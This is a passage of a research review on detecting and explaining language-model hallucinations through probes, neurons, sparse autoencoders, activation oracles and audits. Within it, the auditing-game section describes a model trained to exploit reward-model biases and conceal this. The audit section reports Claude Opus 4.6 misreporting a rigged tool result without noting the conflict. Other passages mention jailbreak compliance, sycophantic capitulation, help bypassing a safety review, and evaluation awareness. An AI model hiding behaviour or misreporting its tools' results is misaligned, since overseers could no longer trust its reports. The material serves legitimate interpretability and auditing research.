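Logical contradictions are harder to detect than invented details. O'Neill and colleagues wrote short stories with endings that conflict with an earlier fact, such as a bald character going for a haircut. Their observer probe had an F1 of 0.75 on these stories and Lookback Lens had 0.48, although both had done well on news summaries. If half of the endings were contradictory, flagging every ending would give an F1 of 0.67, so the probe would be only modestly better.

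The easiest factual hallucinations to detect are inventions about subjects the model knows little about. Some errors about familiar subjects are also detectable. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then changed the prompt. The models then got 3% to 14% of these questions wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox under a prompt that asked for truthful and accurate responses. Linear probes trained to separate such errors from correct answers under one type of prompt worked nearly as well under others, losing less than five percentage points.

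Simhi and colleagues also found that models that knew the same answers made different errors, and that a probe detected a model's errors better when trained on that model's own mistakes. The hidden states of the model that wrote a text may therefore contain information about factual hallucinations that is missing from the hidden states of another model reading it.

Errors that follow a strong association remain the hardest to detect. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, they made up 16% of LLaMA-3-8B's wrong answers overall, but about 1% for the least popular subjects and about 29% for the most popular.

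## Experiments that change the model's internals

A detector can be accurate even if it reads a part of the network that plays no role in the error. Suppose a model guesses whenever an internal value $a$ is high, and a second value $b$ is a copy of $a$ that no later layer uses. A probe on $b$ would predict the guesses as well as a probe on $a$. But setting $b$ to zero would not change the model's output, whereas the guessing would stop if $a$ were set to zero.

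Researchers intervene by switching a component off, scaling its activity, or steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the hidden state. Any large change can damage a model and make it err more often, so a rise in hallucinations is weak evidence that a component matters unless the same change to random components causes a smaller rise. A fall in hallucinations is harder to produce by accident, but a model that refuses every question also stops hallucinating. A component may still matter even if changing it has no effect, because other parts of the network may do the same job.

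### Familiar names and the default refusal

The best-known mechanism affects whether a chatbot answers a question at all. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) described part of it using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. These directions, called features, often match a recognizable concept. The study found features for names that a model has information about and others for names it doesn't. Changing these features affected whether the model treated a question as one it could answer.

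In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced more of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a related kind of network, with 30 million features, to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks. For each prompt they studied, they then graphed which features raised or lowered the activity of others. Because the graph describes the imitation, they checked it by changing the same features in the original model.

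One prompt was a question about which sport Michael Batkin plays, and the model has no information about that name. It responded with an apology and wrote that it couldn't find a record of him. In the graph, features related to sport made the model more likely to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features that respond to almost any question to the assistant activate this group, so the model refuses by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the group further.

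When the prompt named Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". To test this, Lindsey and colleagues switched on the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes answered with words such as "Underspecified".

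These hallucinations were induced, but Lindsey and colleagues also traced one that the model produced by itself. They asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it said it couldn't confidently name a paper. Several of the "known answer" features were active in the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When they suppressed these features strongly enough, the model refused to answer.

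So the model recognized the name without being able to recall a paper, and the recognition was enough to switch off the refusal. This explains why it answered but not why it chose that title, which Lindsey and colleagues describe as a reasonable guess about a deep-learning researcher. This effect may also be one reason errors about familiar subjects are hard to detect.

The hallucination experiments trace just four prompts in one model, and only the Karpathy prompt led to a hallucination without intervention. Across all the topics in the study, the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt unexpectedly did not produce a refusal, and most interesting effects required pushing features far beyond their normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude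 that they found only part of the mechanism.

The graphs also treat the original model's attention weights as fixed, so they can show what a feature contributes once attention has moved it, but not why a head attended to one token rather than another.

### H-Neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons associated with hallucination. A feed-forward block expands a token's hidden state into thousands of numbers, each the activity of one neuron, and then compresses them again. Gemma-3-4B has 348,160 neurons across its layers.

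To find the relevant neurons, Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining to answer. GPT-4o marked the words that contained the answer itself, so that filler such as "The answer is" could be treated separately. For each neuron $j$ and token $t$, they computed

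$$c_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert y_t^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert y_t \rVert},$$

where $y_t$ is the output of the whole block and $y_t^{(j)}$ is the part that comes from that neuron. If the output has a length of 10 and the neuron's part has a length of 0.2, the neuron's contribution is 0.02.

They averaged these contributions over the answer words and separately over the other words. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish the answer words of hallucinated answers from everything else, including the other words in those same answers. (The printed formula reverses the labels for the two kinds of answer, but the text makes the intention clear.) An L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, set most weights to exactly zero. The few neurons that kept a positive weight are the "H-Neurons", about nine in Llama-3.1-8B and 35 in Gemma-3-4B.

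Gao and colleagues tested the classifiers on single sampled answers to general questions (TriviaQA and NQ-Open), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". The table shows the percentage of answers the classifiers labeled correctly. The numbers in brackets are for classifiers trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

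| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
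| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The H-Neurons were more accurate than random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, where the H-Neurons' accuracy was 43.1%, although Gao and colleagues write that H-Neurons do better across all models and settings. One possible reason is that accuracy depends on a fixed threshold. If unfamiliar names raise or lower every neuron's contribution in this model, the threshold could be in the wrong place even if hallucinated answers still tend to score higher. An AUROC would have shown whether this happened. A handful of random neurons is also a weak baseline, and the table doesn't compare the H-Neurons with a probe on the full hidden state or with the probability of the answer.

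### What happens when the neurons are amplified

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of the H-Neurons by factors from 0, which switches them off, to 3. They measured how often each model went along with a prompt when it shouldn't:

- It answered a question with a false premise, for example about the feathers of cats.
- It adopted false claims from a supplied text.
- It abandoned a correct answer after the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
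- It gave harmful information in response to a prompt designed to get around its safety training.

Compliance generally rose with the factor in all four tests. The average slope was about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. The increase wasn't always steady. Gemma-3-4B, for instance, gave in to the user's doubt more often at first and then less often as the factor rose. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result. In this view, a model that invents an answer is complying with the expectation that it will provide one.

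This would explain more than a detector's score does, but Gao and colleagues describe no comparison in which they amplified random neurons, so some of the rise could come from disturbing the model. Also, none of the four tests measures how often a model invents an answer to an ordinary factual question. In the second test, a model that repeats a false claim is staying faithful to its source, so the answer isn't a contextual hallucination.

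The strength of the L1 penalty, which determines how many neurons remain, was set to jointly maximize the classifier's accuracy and the model's performance on TriviaQA with those neurons switched off. The second criterion favours sets of neurons that the model can lose without answering worse, so good trivia performance after switching them off would be partly a result of the selection.

The classifiers also worked on base models, the versions not yet trained as assistants. Their AUROCs were well above chance in all six models and exceeded 0.86 on TriviaQA for the two Mistral models. The H-Neurons' weights also changed less than most during the later training. These results are good evidence that the signal comes from pretraining, as the explanation by Kalai and colleagues would suggest. They don't show that the neurons already caused hallucinations in the base models, because this part of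 the study only measured the neurons' activity and didn't change it.

Gao and colleagues write that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough for effective control, and that a better method would have to keep the model useful.

### Tests of the H-Neurons

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained similar classifiers in six domains on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and tested each classifier in all six domains. The average AUROC was 0.783 in the domain a classifier was trained on and 0.563 in the others. They conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different neurons, and that a detector needs calibration for each kind.

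But several of the domains don't test factual recall. The financial task is to label the sentiment of a sentence, the moral task is to judge whether an action is acceptable, and the code task is to spot security flaws. Labeling a neutral sentence "positive" is a mistake, but few people would call it a hallucination. The drop to 0.563 therefore shows that these neurons aren't a general error signal, but it is weaker evidence about whether they transfer between kinds of factual hallucination.

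Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, provide a closer test by repeating the selection on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, with the same three question sets as Gao and colleagues. The Gemma classifiers used only four to nine neurons and had AUROCs of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. Classifiers trained on one question set and tested on another scored between 0.626 and 0.868. So the signal transfers between sets of factual questions, but how well depends heavily on the pair.

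Cavus and colleagues also asked whether the selected neurons are special. Suppose two neurons always have the same activity, and a classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them. It could put all the weight on one neuron or 0.5 on each. The L1 penalty is 1 in both cases, so small differences in the data can decide between them. The L2 penalty, which sums the squared weights, is 1 for a single neuron but 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the pair, so it favours splitting the weight. If the two penalties select very different neurons, the L1 selection probably leaves out others that carry the same information.

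The results fit this explanation. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one unselected neuron. At most a quarter of the neurons chosen with the L1 penalty were also among the top neurons with the L2 penalty. Retraining on resampled data changed the selection considerably. The selections for BioASQ and NQ-Open shared no neurons, yet the NQ-Open classifier had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ.

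Cavus and colleagues then intervened on the neurons and measured the percentage of correct answers to 500 questions:

| Model and questions | Unchanged | H-Neurons switched off | H-Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

They interpret this as a causal effect of the H-Neurons as a group, which random neurons from the same layers don't reproduce. The evidence is fairly weak. Their two significance tests compare the model with its H-Neurons switched off to the unchanged model, and neither includes the random neurons. For Gemma, switching off the H-Neurons lowered accuracy by only one percentage point more than changing random neurons did. For MedGemma, changing random neurons shifted accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as switching off the H-Neurons did, though in the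 opposite direction.

It is also surprising that switching off these neurons lowered accuracy in both models. If the neurons promote hallucination, accuracy might be expected to rise. One explanation would fit the theory of Gao and colleagues. Cavus and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that guessed less and admitted ignorance more often would lose some lucky guesses and score lower. But slight damage to the model could produce the same accuracy figures. Cavus and colleagues didn't check whether the intervention harmed the model's other abilities, and they call this the most important test still to do.

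### Neurons behind false citations

Citations allow a more specific test because each field in a reference can be wrong separately. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine models write about 108,000 references on computer science topics from memory, then checked the title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a code that identifies a publication). Author lists were wrong most often. In Qwen2.5-32B, linear probes trained on one field detected errors in that field with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92, but scored only 0.46 to 0.59 when tested on another field.

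Chen and colleagues addressed some of the L1 penalty's problems in selecting neurons by adding a small L2 penalty, repeating the selection on 20 random subsamples and keeping only neurons chosen in more than 60% of them. This left between 30 and 224 neurons per field, out of about 1.77 million. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron passed the 60% threshold.

They then changed the activity of each field's neurons and had the model write new references. The table shows the percentage of correct entries in the field whose neurons they changed:

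| Field | Unchanged | Neurons switched off | Neurons multiplied by four | Random neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

Amplifying the neurons made every field worse. Multiplying the title neurons by four also reduced accuracy to 0% for authors, 10.6% for years and 2.4% for DOIs, which looks more like general damage than a specific tendency to invent titles. The model hadn't broken down completely, since its output kept the required format. The comparison with random neurons only covers switching them off, so the table doesn't show what multiplying 224 random neurons by four would do.

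The improvements in titles and authors are more interesting, because damaging a model rarely makes it more accurate, but they are small. Each condition used about 100 references (ten topics, two citation styles and five references per prompt), so a difference of six percentage points can easily arise by chance. The other three fields barely improved or got worse.

Switching off random neurons lowered title accuracy by 16 points. This is a surprisingly large effect for changing at most 224 of 1.77 million neurons, and it may mean that the results vary a lot between runs. Switching off the year neurons slightly lowered year accuracy but raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.2%, almost as much as switching off the author neurons did. The experiment provides some evidence that these neurons influence citation errors, but little evidence that each group controls one field.

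### Unsupported statements and the source text

The experiments above concern facts recalled from memory. *ReDeEP* (2024) proposes that contextual hallucinations occur when certain attention heads, called copying heads, fail to carry over information from the supplied text, while some feed-forward blocks add too much of what the model learned in training. In the TechCorp example, weak copying of "missed" and a strong learned association between "expectations" and "exceeded" would together produce the false summary.

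ReDeEP turns this account into a detector by measuring the contributions of the copying heads and the feed-forward blocks. Its correction method strengthens those heads and weakens those blocks when the risk of hallucination seems high. The correction could support the account, provided the same adjustment to other heads and blocks reduces hallucination less.

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) compares ReDeEP with a new detector, RAGLens. RAGLens passes the hidden state of every answer token through a sparse autoencoder and records the highest value that each feature reaches. It uses the maximum because an average would dilute features that are rarely active. If a feature has a value of 3 on one invented date and 0 on the other 29 tokens, its maximum is 3 but its average is only 0.1. RAGLens keeps the features that carry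 the most information about the labels and learns a separate curve for each, which converts the feature's maximum into a contribution to the estimated risk of hallucination. It then adds up the contributions.

On answers from Llama-2 models, with people's labels, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | RAGTruth, 7B | RAGTruth, 13B | Dolly, 7B | Dolly, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.711 | 0.803 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
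| ReDeEP | 0.746 | 0.824 | 0.795 | 0.842 |
| RAGLens | 0.841 | 0.896 | 0.876 | 0.857 |

RAGLens adds up the features' contributions to get its score, so a user can see which features raised the score and at which words they were active. This can point to an invented number or name, so RAGLens can help locate a hallucination as well as detect it. It does not forecast hallucinations, because the features are active during the unsupported text and the detector calculates its score from the finished answer.

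A breakdown of the score explains why the detector gave a warning, not why the model made the error. Xiong and colleagues found that changing the supplied passages changed the activity of the selected features. This shows that the features respond to the source, as a useful detector's features should. To show that they cause unsupported statements, an experiment would have to change the features and leave the passages alone. Their correction method works through text, showing the model a warning, with the suspect words highlighted if needed, and asking for a revision.

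The observer probes in the previous section did about as well as RAGLens on Llama-2-13B's RAGTruth answers, without access to that model's hidden states. RAGLens's score could therefore also come largely from features that detect a mismatch between the answer and the documents.

### Directions that predict errors but don't control them

If a probe's direction causes hallucinations, moving the hidden state along it should change how often they occur. Roy and colleagues tested this on the seven models from their position-zero study. They took the difference between the average hidden states for wrong and correct answers and added it to the hidden state just before the answer began. They tried six strengths, up to three standard deviations in either direction. No wrong answer became correct in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. They also corrected no wrong answers when they repeated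 the test at the final layer or with random sampling of the answers.

The researchers offer two explanations for the steering failure. The direction may be correlated with hallucinations without causing them, or it may have a causal role but need a different kind of intervention. Each main test changed the hidden state at one layer and one position. Inference-Time Intervention, an earlier method, also steers towards a "truth" direction, and its developers reported better answers on TruthfulQA, so other steering methods may not fail in the same way.

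The test was also very strict, because it counted only correct answers as successes. If a model has no information about who won an award, changing its confidence can't supply the name. At best, steering could make the model refuse to answer, which this experiment would count as a failure. The result is more informative for questions where the model does store the right answer, but Roy and colleagues didn't separate these from the rest.

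A rate of exactly zero is odd. Qwen2.5-7B got roughly 180 of the 500 questions wrong, and with random sampling, a few of those answers should become correct by luck even if steering does nothing useful. It would help to know how often steering changed the answers. The results are good evidence that this intervention doesn't correct errors, but they don't rule out that the direction plays some causal role.

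A probe can help reduce hallucinations even if its direction doesn't cause them. Prasad and colleagues used probes as graders in reinforcement learning, which required the probes to grade the results reliably but not to identify the part of the network that produced the error.

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) gives a clearer example of a signal that predicts answers without controlling them. Ghosh told Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models labeled between 41% and 89% of the falsehoods people believed at that time as true, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The outputs of probes trained to read truth from the hidden states shifted in the same direction, as if the models now represented the falsehoods as true.

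Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the hidden states. If the answers depended on these directions, the persona's effect should have mostly disappeared, but it shrank by only 0% to 13%. Readings from another probe, placed where the model produces its answer, correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but that probe's direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh found similar results when the models wrote full sentences.

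This resembles the example of the unused copy $b$, except that the directions seem to contribute a little in some models. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism, and the results cover only linear probes. The experiment also can't show whether truth directions matter in ordinary hallucinations, such as invented citations, because a model may produce false statements differently when it is playing a requested role.

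## Audits of whole models

A detector scores one answer at a time, whereas auditors of a whole model look for patterns of failure across many answers and try to find their causes, usually before the model's release. For instance, an auditor might find that a model invents page numbers whenever a prompt demands a fixed number of references. The developer could then change the training data to prevent this group of errors, while a detector could only flag them as they occur.

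Auditors can question a model, edit its prompts or search its training data without looking inside it. Examining the internals is worth the trouble only if it reveals causes that these simpler methods miss.

### Auditing games

An auditor's conclusions are hard to check because nobody knows the true cause of most behaviours. In an auditing game, researchers avoid this problem by training a model to have a hidden behaviour or goal, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

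*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used an auditing game from earlier work. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose training text included documents about an invented paper from the University of Oxford. The invented paper claimed that all reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. To win, the AI agents auditing the model had to establish that it had learned about these biases as a known phenomenon, so it wasn't enough to notice that the model had put chocolate in an omelette recipe.

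Agents with a tool that describes hidden states in words could win without searching the training data. Sparse autoencoder features did not reliably help. But the word-based tool had an advantage, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied it at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model biases. A version trained at a later layer picked up individual biases but nothing about reward models. An auditor investigating an unfamiliar failure would not know in advance which layer to read.

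Success in these games may not carry over to hallucinations that arise naturally. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out that planting a behaviour tends to leave content in the hidden states that appears nowhere in the prompt. In one game, a model gives hints about a secret word but never writes it. An auditor can find the word by picking a concept that is active at the start of the model's reply but missing from the conversation. A natural behaviour usually depends on something in the prompt, which the auditor can already see but must work out which part matters. Some hallucinations may not even have a cause in the prompt. If a model guesses a birthday because the date was missing from its training data, it has no hidden date or goal for the auditor to find.

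### Turning hidden states into sentences

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about hidden states. An oracle is a copy of the model under study with some additional trained weights. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this statement true?" Early in the network, the software adds a hidden state $v$ from the studied model to the placeholder's own hidden state $h$, after scaling $v$ to the same length:

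$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The oracle then answers in ordinary words. It learned this from about a million examples of answering questions about the studied model's instructions, classifying texts and predicting the words before or after a passage. In the secret-word game, it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often give wrong answers and don't indicate uncertainty.

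They also tried an oracle on hallucinations, but only in one example. Qwen3-8B described the film *Her* in 14 details, three of which were false. The oracle read the hidden states at individual tokens and answered whether it was confident that the statement was accurate. It flagged three details, and two of them were false. Asking Qwen3-8B follow-up questions about its own statements worked about as well, so they didn't pursue the idea. One film description is too little evidence to compare the two methods. On long answers, Obeso and colleagues' probes did far better than asking the model about its own sentences.

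Most of an oracle's training questions need known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder doesn't need any. It consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer reads a hidden state $h$ and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the hidden state, producing an estimate $\hat h$. The training loop has four steps:

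1. The model under study reads some text, and the researchers record a hidden state from one layer.
2. The verbalizer writes descriptions of this hidden state.
3. The reconstructor turns each description back into a hidden state.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors, while the reconstructor learns to reduce its error on the descriptions it received.

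The score is the share of variation in the hidden states that the reconstruction captures,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. If always guessing the average gave a mean squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the score would be 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

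The score does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both networks on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. After the full training, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

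### A misreported result

In its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, a user gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to run code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Its answer was true but contradicted the supplied text, like answering that Google was founded in 1998 when the passage gives 2001.

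The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 while reading the problem and used that answer instead of the tool's. Some also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. They checked the first part of the explanation with the kind of graph that Lindsey and colleagues used to trace refusals. Features for "ends with 91" were active throughout the problem and outweighed the feature for the tool's 492.

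Two methods therefore support the same explanation of one error. An intervention would have tested it more directly, for example by suppressing the early answer to see whether the model then reported 492. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did intervene in another case, where the descriptions suggested that the model planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". They rewrote a description to be about a mouse, converted both versions into hidden states and steered the model along the difference. This worked about half the time, and when it did, the model usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house". At least in this example, the description captured something that influenced the output.

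Karvonen, Ong and colleagues later examined whether auditors had needed the autoencoder to think of the explanation for the arithmetic error. They described the behaviour without its cause to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for likely explanations. Both models ranked the right one first in all ten attempts. An auditor could therefore have thought of the explanation without the autoencoder, although the tool may still have helped to confirm it.

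### False details in the descriptions

The autoencoder also hallucinates. Given a text about Korean historical records, it generated the false claim that the text mentioned a source called *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare its descriptions with the texts and found a substantial rate of false claims. The rate stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

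Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varied too much to reliably check any single claim.

These checks cover only claims about the input, which can be compared with the text. A claim that the model suspected a trick can't be checked this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and test the resulting hypotheses by other methods. The tool also takes too much compute for routine monitoring, because it writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state. The researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

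### Errors in ordinary conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to study behaviours that nobody planted. It finds surprising behaviours in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to see what causes them. For the main evaluation, it worked as follows:

1. The model under study answered 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 read the answers and picked out unexpected behaviours that occurred at least 30% of the time.
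3. An AI agent tried about 10 to 15 edits to each prompt. For every edit, it collected 30 new answers and measured how often the behaviour occurred.
4. A judge, also a language model, scored how well these experiments supported the agent's explanation, and the researchers kept only the well-supported cases.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the values 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma misstated the range, claiming for example that these values give 2 to 9. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 answers. With the names "upper" and "lower", it appeared in about 57%. When the agent added a comment explaining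 the parameters, the error still appeared in about 73% of answers, and removing the rest of the script made little difference. These experiments are good evidence that the misleading names caused the error.

Gemma's mistake is a contextual hallucination, because the code in the prompt contradicts it. In another case CHIVE found, a model invented a file name when calling a tool because it was instructed to respond with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing. Gemma also made a factual error when it recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. But the study's results don't separate hallucinations from other behaviours, such as odd choices in short stories and help with bypassing a safety review.

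Karvonen, Ong and colleagues then used these experiments to test interpretability tools. A second agent read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the right answer clear, the test used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. These are the AUROCs for telling the edits that mattered from those that didn't, across 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts:

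| What the agent could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Plus natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two tools made Gemini's clearly worse. The tools also didn't help when the model under study was Qwen3-8B or when the agents could make more calls. Another Claude model spent a night optimizing each tool's prompts and settings, without success.

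The main problem seems to be that the tools show what a model represents but rarely what causes what. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually covered both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change. But among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, only three had a description that explicitly identified that part of the prompt as the cause. Weaker clues were common, but they added almost nothing to what the agent could learn from the conversation.

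Sometimes the descriptions misled the agent. In one conversation, a user asked what goals streamers on Twitch set, without naming a channel. Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of a different tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, of whom xqc is one. The agent concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter and lowered its probability of an effect from 0.56 to 0.32, but the change eliminated the behaviour. In another conversation, the descriptions helped. Gemma had explained a fragment of code incorrectly, and the descriptions showed the same stock phrase at every token of the explanation. The agent correctly inferred that Gemma had memorized the mistake and would repeat it even without the surrounding code.

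This is strong evidence that current tools of this kind add little to explanations of simple, frequent errors. It doesn't count against detectors, because the agents had to predict the effect of an edit rather than whether an answer was false. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also let the agents read the hidden states but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment. The study therefore doesn't test interventions such as Lindsey and colleagues' suppression of features.

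The cases were also limited to behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of answers and had a cause that a prompt edit could reveal. This excludes rare fabrications and may exclude errors due to missing knowledge. A successful edit identifies a cause in the prompt but doesn't show what happened inside the network.

In a further experiment, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would change their own answers. Neither model predicted its own changes better than the other model did after training on the same data. The models therefore seemed to learn general facts about the studied model's behavior, without using special access to their own internals.

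### What a system card measures

Developers publish many of their audit results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview measures hallucination with question-and-answer tests. In the test for factual hallucinations, the model answers obscure questions without web search, and its net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. A model with 60 right and 40 wrong answers scores 20, while a model with 45 right, five wrong and 50 abstentions scores 40. A guess with a 10% chance of being right loses 0.8 points on average, so this score doesn't reward wild guessing, which Kalai and colleagues criticize ordinary benchmarks for doing.

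The card also covers questions about things that don't exist. The testers first ask directly whether something exists, then ask a question that assumes it does. They count a model as dishonest if it says the thing doesn't exist when asked directly but then accepts the assumption that it does.

Another test covers what the card calls input hallucinations, in which a model makes false claims about its own tools or the material it has received. In 500 prompts, the user asks for something, such as running code, that requires a tool the model doesn't have. In another 500, some material is missing, such as an attachment. Earlier models often made up the missing tool's output. Mythos Preview had the lowest hallucination rate on both sets. However, Anthropic selected prompts on which Claude Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate, so the comparison makes that model look worse than a neutral set would.

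The card's separate section on the model's internals has headings on aggressive actions, hiding wrongdoing and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested), but not on hallucination. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues mention similar uses of interpretability tools in the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, such as looking for signs that a model is reasoning about its grader. Developers need the internals less for factual questions, because they can check the answers against the facts but have no such check on whether a model suspects a test. The arithmetic case from the Opus 4.6 audit falls in between, because the misreported result was obvious and only its cause was uncertain.

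In a summary of their study, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive evidence. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tools' findings with what someone could conclude from the conversation alone. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much the tools contributed.

### Lies and hallucinations

Some auditors look for lies, which are different from hallucinations. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. Even a perfect lie detector would miss a wrongly guessed birthday if the model had no belief about the right date. It would also miss a popular myth if the model represented the myth as true.

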